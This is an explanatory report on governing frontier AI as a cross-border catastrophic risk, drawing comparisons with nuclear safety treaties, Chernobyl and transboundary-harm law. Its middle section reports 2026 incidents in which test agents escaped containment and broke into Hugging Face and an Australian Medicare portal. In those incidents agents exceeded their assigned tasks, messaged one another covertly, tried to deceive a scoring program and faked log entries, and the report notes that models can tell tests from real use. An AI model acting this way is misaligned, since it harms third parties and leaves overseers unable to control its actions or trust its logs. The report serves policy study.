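# Frontier AI as a catastrophic risk that crosses borders: comparisons with biosecurity, nuclear safety and aviation

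## Why frontier AI is compared with hazards that cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few developers, mostly private companies in the United States and China, build them using very large computing resources. Since 2023 some scientists, company heads and governments have argued that states should treat these systems much as they treat nuclear reactors, pathogen laboratories and aircraft, which are useful but can injure people in countries that had no part in running them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, recall a letter in which leading machine-learning scientists placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that independent testers examine a frontier system before release, as they would an aircraft, and that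 governments be able to block it if it fails. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomed the aim but objected that the plan relied on a group of democracies, while the harm would not stop at their borders.

### What the terms mean

A transboundary hazard is an activity in one state that can seriously harm people or property in another. A nuclear reactor is one because wind can carry its fallout across borders. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a UN advisory body, calls AI "transboundary in structure and application". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a study led jointly from Beijing and Cambridge, goes further and argues that one country's rules struggle to constrain the risks and that no country can remain unaffected. That is a strong claim about AI in general. Different harms would cross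 borders by different routes, and whether the claim holds for a particular harm depends on its route.

"Frontier" is an awkward word to use in a law because the frontier moves. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition and describes some based on capability and others based on compute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by what systems can do and sets no number. Lawmakers often want a number, though, and they usually base it on compute, the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, and 10^26 FLOP is the usual reference point. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that much work, while 10,000 such chips running without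 interruption would need about 116 days. Under a capability threshold, a rule applies once a model shows some dangerous ability, however much compute went into it.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, stresses in its *Preliminary Report* that agents can work fast and with little human oversight. These properties make agents useful, but they also let a mistake continue for some time before anyone notices.

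### Four risks and how they would reach other countries

Four catastrophic risks recur in governments' documents: large cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) credits this finding to the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank that studied documents from the United States, China, the European Union, Brazil, India, South Korea, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The group wants a global compact on these risks, so it has some stake in finding agreement, and the documents range from enacted laws to guidance. Governments that list the same risks may also disagree about how likely they are.

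Cyberattacks cross borders most easily, because the same software runs everywhere. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes models that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program used worldwide. An attacker who finds such a flaw first can attack hospitals or power companies in any country if they have not yet installed the fix. Zeng and colleagues cite 11,079 incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded between July 2023 and June 2024, of which 322 affected several member states. That count includes cyberattacks of every kind, so it does not show how much AI adds to the risk.

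A model might give a novice the laboratory knowledge he lacks to make a biological weapon, and a contagious agent would then cross borders with the people it infects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This does not show that the models would provide such help, and someone with a good written protocol must still obtain materials and do the bench work. Chemical weapons fit the pattern less well because a toxic agent mostly injures people near the place of release, though the assistance can still cross a border, from a model in one state to a user in another.

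Mass manipulation crosses borders because platforms serve many countries, so an operator in one state can address voters in another in their own language. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a laboratory experiment in which a model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Outside the laboratory, the damage to trust and elections would build up slowly, and investigators would struggle to trace it to one model. Of the four risks, this one fits least well under a definition that requires serious harm to people or property.

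Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. ICT4Peace lists self-copying and acquiring resources among the abilities under this heading. An agent with both abilities might move to computers in several countries, after which no single government could shut it down. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions: a misaligned goal (one at odds with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He holds that all three came together in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems. However, the panel gives no probability for severe loss of control, and *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary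 from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), calls it the most debated of the four risks.

### Why a state acting alone does too little

The case for international rules starts from the fact that a developer's home state collects most of the profit, tax revenue and strategic advantage from a frontier system, while an accident can hurt people anywhere. The home state also bears the expense and delay of precautions that make everyone safer. Economists call a benefit that people receive whether or not they pay for it a public good, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that AI safety, as a public good, may be underfunded by default. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that states and firms may rationally hold back on precautions when they can rely on others to bear the risk, or when the harm looks too diffuse or uncertain to justify spending now.

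Suppose a safety measure costs 20 and removes an expected worldwide loss of 100 (the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do). The world gains 80. But the state that must pay for the measure bears only 10 of the 100. If it counts only its own losses, it declines, because it would spend 20 to save 10.

More generally, suppose a state can pay c for a measure that removes a worldwide loss L, and a share s of that loss would fall on the state. The world gains whenever L > c, but the state acts alone only when sL > c. If s is one tenth and c is 20, the state will not act alone to take any measure that removes between 20 and 200 of worldwide loss, although the world would be better off with it.

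The same arithmetic also limits the argument. Above 200, the state acts by itself out of self-interest. A government that expected an enormous catastrophe would take the first precautions without a treaty, though it might not take the last and most expensive ones. Each state's share of the harm matters too. A state that bore 25 of the 100 would pay for the measure in the example by itself, and the countries with the leading developers are large. So for the very largest risks, the case for joint action depends more on rivalry.

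Suppose a state bears 30 of the 100. The precaution still costs 20, and holding back while a rival races ahead costs a further 15 in lost position. Acting alone, the state would give up 35 to save 30, so it declines. If the rival takes the same precaution at the same time, neither falls behind, and each gives up 20 to save at least 30. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns of this kind of race to the bottom between companies and between countries, which shared standards could help them avoid.

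A promise is not enough, because each side can gain by breaking it. Once its rival has committed, a state that secretly skips its own precaution saves 20 and gains a lead worth 15, but loses only 30. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar temptation among companies, each of which benefits from its competitors' spending on security but would rather not pay for its own.

This is the reason for calls for common monitoring, which would let each state see whether the other is holding back too. Monitoring would also pool experience. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no one country or organisation sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. Shared science would narrow the disagreement over how large L is, and rivals can share safety findings that give little competitive edge. *The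 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information. Binding limits are meant to remove the temptation to cheat. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposed treaty, would create a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, and a mechanism for settling disputes. It would also prohibit developing AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist.

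### Objections

AI is a general-purpose technology, so limiting it sacrifices more benefits than limiting reactors does. Klyman and Piliero point out that nuclear inspectors can look for steps peculiar to bomb-making, such as enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas nothing separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. A system that helps chemists make a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Limits hinder defenders as well as attackers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that advanced models helped raise the number of security fixes in the Firefox browser from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The benefits of AI also cross borders, so a government that ignores foreigners overlooks the foreign patients and researchers whom a delay would hurt, as well as the foreign victims of an accident. Spillovers can therefore be a reason against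 limits as well as for them, and the theory doesn't settle which effect is larger. The benefits lost also depend on where the limit is set. A rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP would not cover AlphaFold, a specialised system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins.

Governments also disagree about the size of the risk. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* includes the position that "frontier AI" is simply hype among the views it reports, and no AI system has yet caused deaths on the scale of an epidemic or a nuclear strike. In the example above, a government that thinks the disaster is a tenth as likely will put the expected loss at 10 instead of 100, so a measure costing 20 would not be worthwhile even for the world as a whole. Many disputes about international rules are really about this number. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma": governments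 that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Rules may also fail to restrain some countries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the possibility that countries will sign safety agreements and continue development in secret, through classified programmes or private companies. A state that complied would then be taking precautions alone while believing that its rival was doing the same. Countries outside an agreement pose a related problem. They can publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run and which nobody can recall afterwards. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* observes that China's open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, beyond the reach of any regime that covers only Western developers.

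Others doubt that international rules are necessary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. National law could require each of them to notify the government before a run, disclose its security arrangements and share the results of its safety tests. The concentration of developers in two countries supports this view. By the panel's count, institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025 (a wider class than frontier models), so two competent governments could regulate nearly all of the important developers. Twelve companies also published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count, but developers set the thresholds in those frameworks themselves, without outside verification.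 And a legislature that weighs only national losses will stop adding safeguards once they no longer benefit its own country. How much protection is then missing depends on s, the home state's share of the loss, which nobody has measured.

### Five questions for any comparison

Reactors, aircraft and germs resemble AI in some respects and not in others. Five questions bring out the differences that matter for an agreement.

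1. What can be observed from outside? Other states can fairly easily notice the movement of reactors, fuel or centrifuges. A finished AI model is a file, although the chips and data centres that produced it are bulky and use a great deal of power.

2. Who holds the hazard? A government can give an undertaking about its own arsenal. Where private firms hold the hazard, the government must also be able and willing to control the firms, and of the 53 notable machine-learning models that Klyman and Piliero count for 2023, firms built 51.

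3. How fast does harm spread? If it takes days or weeks, a prompt warning to the neighbours gives them time to act. An attack over a network may be finished before anyone has drafted the warning, and then most of the protection has to come beforehand.

4. What evidence of danger exists beforehand? Hiroshima and Nagasaki came before nuclear governance. Evidence about frontier AI comes largely from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

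5. Why would states comply? They may fear detection, or want the benefits that come with membership, or simply judge that the rule protects them as well. One proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is to make access to the latest AI chips conditional on accepting oversight. That gives a state a reason to join for as long as it cannot get comparable chips elsewhere.

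## AI agents that entered foreign systems in 2026, and the law of harm across borders

In June and July 2026, AI agents being trained and tested by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organisations' computer systems without being asked to. Two of the incidents are publicly documented in detail. One involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and the other involved a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Only the Medicare incident clearly crossed a border, because Hugging Face is also a US company. But the Hugging Face attack is better documented, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching its records after that attack.

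### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had switched off the restrictions it places on public models so that it could measure the most the models could do. It relied on an isolated environment to contain them. On 8 July some of the agents escaped onto the public internet. From 11 to 13 July they entered Hugging Face's live systems, where they ran their own code, obtained access keys and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model powered most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, powered a smaller part.

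Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company had also gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had extensive evidence of its own, having reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm in OpenAI's network led its staff to a set of stolen access keys, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those keys after the attack. The attack had been over for a week by the time the companies made this connection. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

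OpenAI could have responded sooner. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported odd activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alarm on 5 July revealed that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, changed some settings and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

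METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best source on what the agents were doing and why. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents on the board had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they tried to deceive the program that would score them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

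METR's investigators depended on OpenAI, which set the period they would examine, supplied the data and could redact anything non-public. METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It also admits that it considered whether its report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. So the counts are rough, and the account of motive is an interpretation of the written reasoning of the agents under investigation. Those agents had also faked entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, which is a problem for anyone who hopes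 to police AI through a developer's own logs.

Yoshua Bengio saw the conditions for loss of control come together in this episode, and for several days nobody at OpenAI was constraining the agents. But people could still stop them once they looked. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending first tried, and failed, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In the early hours of 19 June (18 June in the United States), it then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the agency Services Australia,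 and retrieved public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

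OpenAI emailed Australia 83 days after the intrusion, and had known what its agent had done for at least 29 of those days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to give notice with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its own systems, but Australia learned of its breach only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. No law required OpenAI to do so, and both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament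 that notification was at their discretion (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

The delay was avoidable. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI was monitoring its training runs in real time and had just alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

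OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Australian officials likewise said that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. The government carried out its own rapid review and in November published its 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of such incidents. It has not released the full report, apparently for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The detailed finding that no personal data leaked is therefore the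 company's own, although Albanese, who had political reasons to be angry, called the direct implications "minor".

### How much the incidents prove

Like OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic failed to contain some of their agents. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked into an outside organisation during a security test, and blamed a misconfiguration that had given the model internet access, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). Anthropic had reported in July that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for Australian cases and told the Sydney hearing that it had found none.

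By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists the behaviour that led to a notice, which ranges from bypassing access controls to "agent spam", such as agents leaving each other messages on public wiki pages. The figure is therefore not a count of break-ins, and it could also be too low, because it includes only what OpenAI has found so far in a review of some 50 petabytes of data. A developer that has searched less will have less to report, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that its agents behaved well.

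The incidents show that a failure inside one company's training or testing can reach a foreign government's computers overnight, and that the government may hear of it months later or not at all. A prompt warning could still have helped the owners of the affected computers repair the weakness before someone else used it.

Neither incident came near catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. The agents were pursuing a test score in one case and health statistics in the other, and neither goal required damage. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that the portal was easy to enter and makes the case poor evidence of what agents could do to a power grid. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence of ability, since hundreds of agents found new flaws and combined them against a company with a competent security team. A catastrophe would require either an agent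 whose goal requires great damage or one that causes great damage by accident while pursuing an ordinary goal. These cases lend more support to the second possibility, because the agents did exceed a limit they had recognised, but neither incident shows how likely it is.

### From a smelter to a general duty of care

International law has long dealt with private businesses whose activities injure people in a neighbouring country. The usual starting point is the Trail Smelter arbitration. A Canadian company smelted lead and zinc at Trail in British Columbia, about eleven kilometres from the United States, and sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The two governments agreed to arbitrate, and in its final decision of 1941 the tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that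 causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. It held Canada responsible although the smelter was private, and it required measuring instruments and emission limits from then on.

The Trail Smelter arbitration is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had largely conceded its responsibility in the treaty that set up the tribunal, and the treaty required the arbitrators to draw on American domestic law as well as international law. The Medicare case also differs in practice, because Australia learned of its injury from the company that had caused it, whereas American scientists could study the smelter's damage in the fields of Washington State.

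Later courts and lawyers turned the principle into a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take the care that a reasonable state would. A state that licenses a dangerous plant, inspects it and enforces its rules has not broken this duty if an accident there still injures its neighbours, but it may well have done so if it let the plant run without rules. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that measures that were once diligent enough may cease to be so as knowledge grows, and that riskier activities demand more care.

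The fullest statement of what such care involves is a text of 2001 by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law. Its articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities are not a treaty. The General Assembly has commended them to governments, and they bind states only where they restate customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. They set out a sequence of steps for the "state of origin", meaning the state where someone plans or carries out the activity:

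1. The state must require its prior authorisation for any activity that carries a risk of significant transboundary harm.
2. It must base that decision on an assessment of the possible harm.
3. If the assessment reveals such a risk, the state must notify the states likely to suffer and pass on the information. It must then hold back its decision while they reply, for up to six months.
4. The states concerned must consult one another, at the request of any of them, on how to prevent the harm or minimise the risk.

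Under another article, if there is an emergency, the state of origin must notify the states likely to be affected without delay and by the fastest means it has.

In the articles, "risk" includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Suppose one activity has an even chance each year of killing 20 people abroad, and another has a one in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000. Both come to ten expected deaths a year, and the articles cover both. They don't cover a low probability of merely significant harm. The frontier AI catastrophes that worry governments would fall into the second category, where nobody has to show that the harm is likely. Somebody would still have to show that the risk is real, and the Commission's commentary refers to what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known.

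The International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, has recognised several of these steps as duties under general international law. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river between them. The Court's 2010 judgment treated environmental impact assessment as a requirement of general international law where a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. It also said that due diligence requires a state to adopt rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor private operators. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and notify under a treaty about the river, but that Argentina had not proved pollution in breach of that treaty. A state can therefore break procedural rules even if no harm is proved. The Court reached a similar result in 2015, when it found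 that Costa Rica should have assessed the impact of a road along its border with Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved significant damage.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to greenhouse gas emissions. Trail and Pulp Mills each involved one source and one neighbouring state, whereas emissions come from many countries and cause harm worldwide. The Court described the standard of care as stringent and said that a state should judge risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. It also said that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private emitters, so nobody has to prove that the emitters acted on the state's behalf. Because the duty protects an interest common to all states, a state can hold another to account even if it has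 suffered no special injury. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, but it answers a possible objection to applying the duty of prevention to AI, which is that the duty covers only harm between neighbouring states.

### Who owed what to whom over the Medicare breach

OpenAI operates from the United States, so the United States is the state of origin and Australia is the affected state. If the agent ran in a data centre in a third country, that country might also count as a state of origin. If there is a duty of prevention, the US government owes it to the Australian government. These rules bind states, so OpenAI itself owed Australia nothing under them. Its obligations come from national law.

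OpenAI's conduct is not automatically the conduct of the United States. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility attribute a private firm's acts to a state mainly where the firm exercises governmental authority, or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Neither condition seems to hold, because OpenAI was running its own model for its own purposes. The United States can be at fault only for failing to take reasonable care to prevent its companies from breaking into the portal.

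On this evidence, it would be hard to show that Washington was negligent in June, because the danger was only partly foreseeable. After the Firefox results of that spring, a well-informed government would have known by June that advanced models could discover ways into computer systems. It was harder to predict that an agent with a question about health spending would force its way into a government server. OpenAI had seen worrying behaviour in its tests since May, but the US government did not necessarily know about it.

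After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, every government knew that AI agents could break out of their test environments and attack third parties. Under a standard of care that rises with knowledge, another such incident would be much harder to excuse.

In June 2026, no US federal law required developers to obtain authorisation before training or testing an agent with internet access, or to assess what the agent might do abroad. If the 2001 articles cover this activity, the lack of these requirements is the best argument against the United States, regardless of how much damage the agent did.

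The argument about harm is weaker. Under the Commission's commentary, "significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, and it must have a real detrimental effect. The agent read some files and left a small one behind, and Australian staff spent time investigating. A tribunal would probably find that this was not significant harm. A state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs, so a claim that the United States failed to prevent significant harm would then fail.

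The emergency article would oblige the US government to alert Australia as soon as it knew of the incident. According to the tabled timeline, OpenAI wrote directly to Services Australia rather than going through a US agency. The US government can only pass on incidents it knows about, so the practical question is whether reasonable care includes requiring companies to report them to it. Even with a good claim, Australia would struggle to find a court to hear it. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, so the Court could hear the case only if the United States consented or a treaty between the two countries provided for it.

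### Harm done through software

All of this assumes that the 2001 articles apply, but they cover only activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this phrase to exclude harm from monetary, economic and similar policies. For example, a central bank does not have to notify foreign governments before it raises interest rates, even though the increase can ruin borrowers in their countries.

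No court has settled how to read the phrase "physical consequences" in the International Law Commission's articles on transboundary harm. On a narrow reading, something physical, such as smoke, water or radiation, must carry the harm from one state to the other, so software would fall outside the articles whatever it did. On a broad reading, the activity need only lead to physical injury or damage, so the articles would cover an agent that shut down a hospital's power supply. The narrow reading fits the examples the Commission had in mind. The broad reading fits the purpose of the phrase, which was to exclude the effects of economic policies such as interest rate changes.

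Copying statistics from a portal falls outside the articles on either reading, unless the altered state of a storage disk counts as a physical consequence, in which case the articles would exclude almost nothing. Among the other risks, mass manipulation looks like the kind of harm the Commission meant to exclude. A biological weapon does physical harm, but if a model only advised the person who built it, the developer's activity led to that harm only through someone else's crime, and the articles do not clearly say how they apply in that case.

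Many states hold that a state violates another's sovereignty if it breaks into computers there and causes sufficiently serious effects. That rule does not help Australia, because the intruder was not acting for the United States. A duty of due diligence would be more useful. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of international law by experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, a state must not allow its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. However, most of the experts thought that this duty arises only when the state knows or should know of the operation, and that it does not require general monitoring or prevention.

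The two governments in this case disagree about due diligence in cyberspace. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation under international law. Australia said in 2017 that a state that knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory, and is able to end it, should take reasonable steps to do so. Even Australia's standard would not have covered the Medicare breach, because the intrusion was over long before anyone at OpenAI recorded it. The law of cyberspace covers software but requires little before harm occurs, so it fills little of the gap left by the 2001 articles, which require care beforehand but may not cover software.

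Criminal law also has a gap, because the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties, including Australia and the United States, to punish access to a computer without right only when it is intentional. OpenAI says it did not intend any such access, and the Australian Federal Police has not opened an investigation. One of the November recommendations is that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. The offence would hold the developer itself to a due diligence test, and Australia could apply it without first settling what the United States owes Australia.

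## Chernobyl and the nuclear safety conventions

No law obliged OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Similarly, no general treaty obliged a state to tell its neighbours about a nuclear accident until 1986, when the Chernobyl disaster led states to adopt one.

### The accident as a failure of notification

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded. Over the following days the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe, but the Soviet government warned nobody abroad. On 28 April, radiation monitors at the gates of Forsmark, a nuclear power station on the Swedish coast, sounded an alarm as workers passed through. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection heard of this at around 10 a.m., according to its *Chernobyl* (1986). At first a leak at Forsmark itself seemed possible. Jensen and Lindhe's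 *Monitoring the fallout* reports that the station evacuated part of its site before it became clear that radiation had risen all along the east coast. In Uppsala, staff of the Geological Survey of Sweden (SGU) took an instrument onto a roof and found a raised level of radiation that was not natural, according to SGU's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*.

Sweden's embassy in Moscow told the Soviet authorities that a severe nuclear accident had probably happened in the southwest of their country, and they denied it, the Kyiv Post recounts. The denials continued for six hours, according to Time. At 9 p.m., nearly 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Moscow television read out four sentences, which admitted that an accident had damaged a reactor but gave neither the date nor the amount of radiation. A White House spokesman said that the United States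 had apparently heard nothing through diplomatic channels either, UPI (1986) reported.

The lost days mattered because the radioactive iodine in fallout, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, is most dangerous in the first weeks. It settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk concentrate the iodine in their thyroid glands. A government with a day's warning can keep cattle indoors and hand out iodine tablets before the cloud arrives.

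### The duty to warn

On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties. One of them, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, applies to accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another state. It covers accidents at private operators' facilities as well as the state's own. A state that has such an accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that the release may reach. It must then promptly send them any information that would help them protect their people, such as the quantity and composition of the release, the weather forecast and its own measurements. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counts 133 parties to the convention, including a few international organisations.

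Two details of this treaty address problems that arose in the Medicare case. OpenAI waited to give warning until it understood what had happened. Under the treaty, a state has no excuse for a similar delay, because it need only send the data "then available". Each party must also name a contact point that is available at all times, whereas OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public.

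However, the treaty leaves the state of origin to judge whether a release could matter abroad, and it sets no radiation level for deciding this. It sets no penalty for failing to notify, and a party can opt out of arbitration and of the International Court of Justice. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a by-product of nuclear fission. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no state sent a notification, so other countries again learned of a release from their own instruments. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm anyone, so Russia may not have broken the treaty even if the material came from there.

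Under the second treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident, a state can ask other states and the IAEA for experts and equipment, but they may decline the request.

### Safety by peer review

Neither treaty regulates how reactors are built or run. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civil power plants on land, until 1994. Each party must have a licensing system and a regulator that is effectively separate from the bodies promoting nuclear power. If an old plant cannot be brought up to standard, the party should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible. The convention provides for no inspections or penalties (IAEA inspectors separately check for diversion to weapons). Instead, each party submits a report every three years for the others to review, according to the British nuclear regulator (ONR, 2026).

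The latest review ended in Vienna in April 2026. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), governments had to submit their reports by 1 September 2025, question one another in writing by 15 December and reply by 16 March. They asked 5,481 questions and left 79 unanswered. France received more than 240, and its regulator drafted questions and comments for more than 80 countries, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Seven groups of countries then spent a week discussing the reports and recorded 164 "challenges" and 57 suggestions, which states are expected to respond to in their next reports.

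This is real scrutiny, though states can soften or avoid it. Each group agrees its findings by consensus, and the group includes the country under review. Of the 98 parties, 33 asked no written questions and thirteen submitted no report. The missing reports are less serious because none of the thirteen has nuclear power plants, but China, which has one of the world's largest fleets of reactors, submitted its report late. Only twelve parties had published their reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting. The IAEA posts the others 90 days after the meeting, unless the country objects.

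Peer review also cannot handle a dispute about who controls a plant. Russian forces have occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine since 2022, and Russia tried to report on the plant as its own. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected this. The official summary reports that an unnamed party had lost control of an installation because of armed conflict, and a footnote records that some parties disagreed about the reporting on Zaporizhzhia.

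### Operators who review one another

The nuclear industry had already built a peer review system of its own. On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operator errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes, and companies cancelled many planned reactors over the next few years. One badly run plant had hurt every reactor owner. In December 1979, the American industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate its members' plants and compare their performance.

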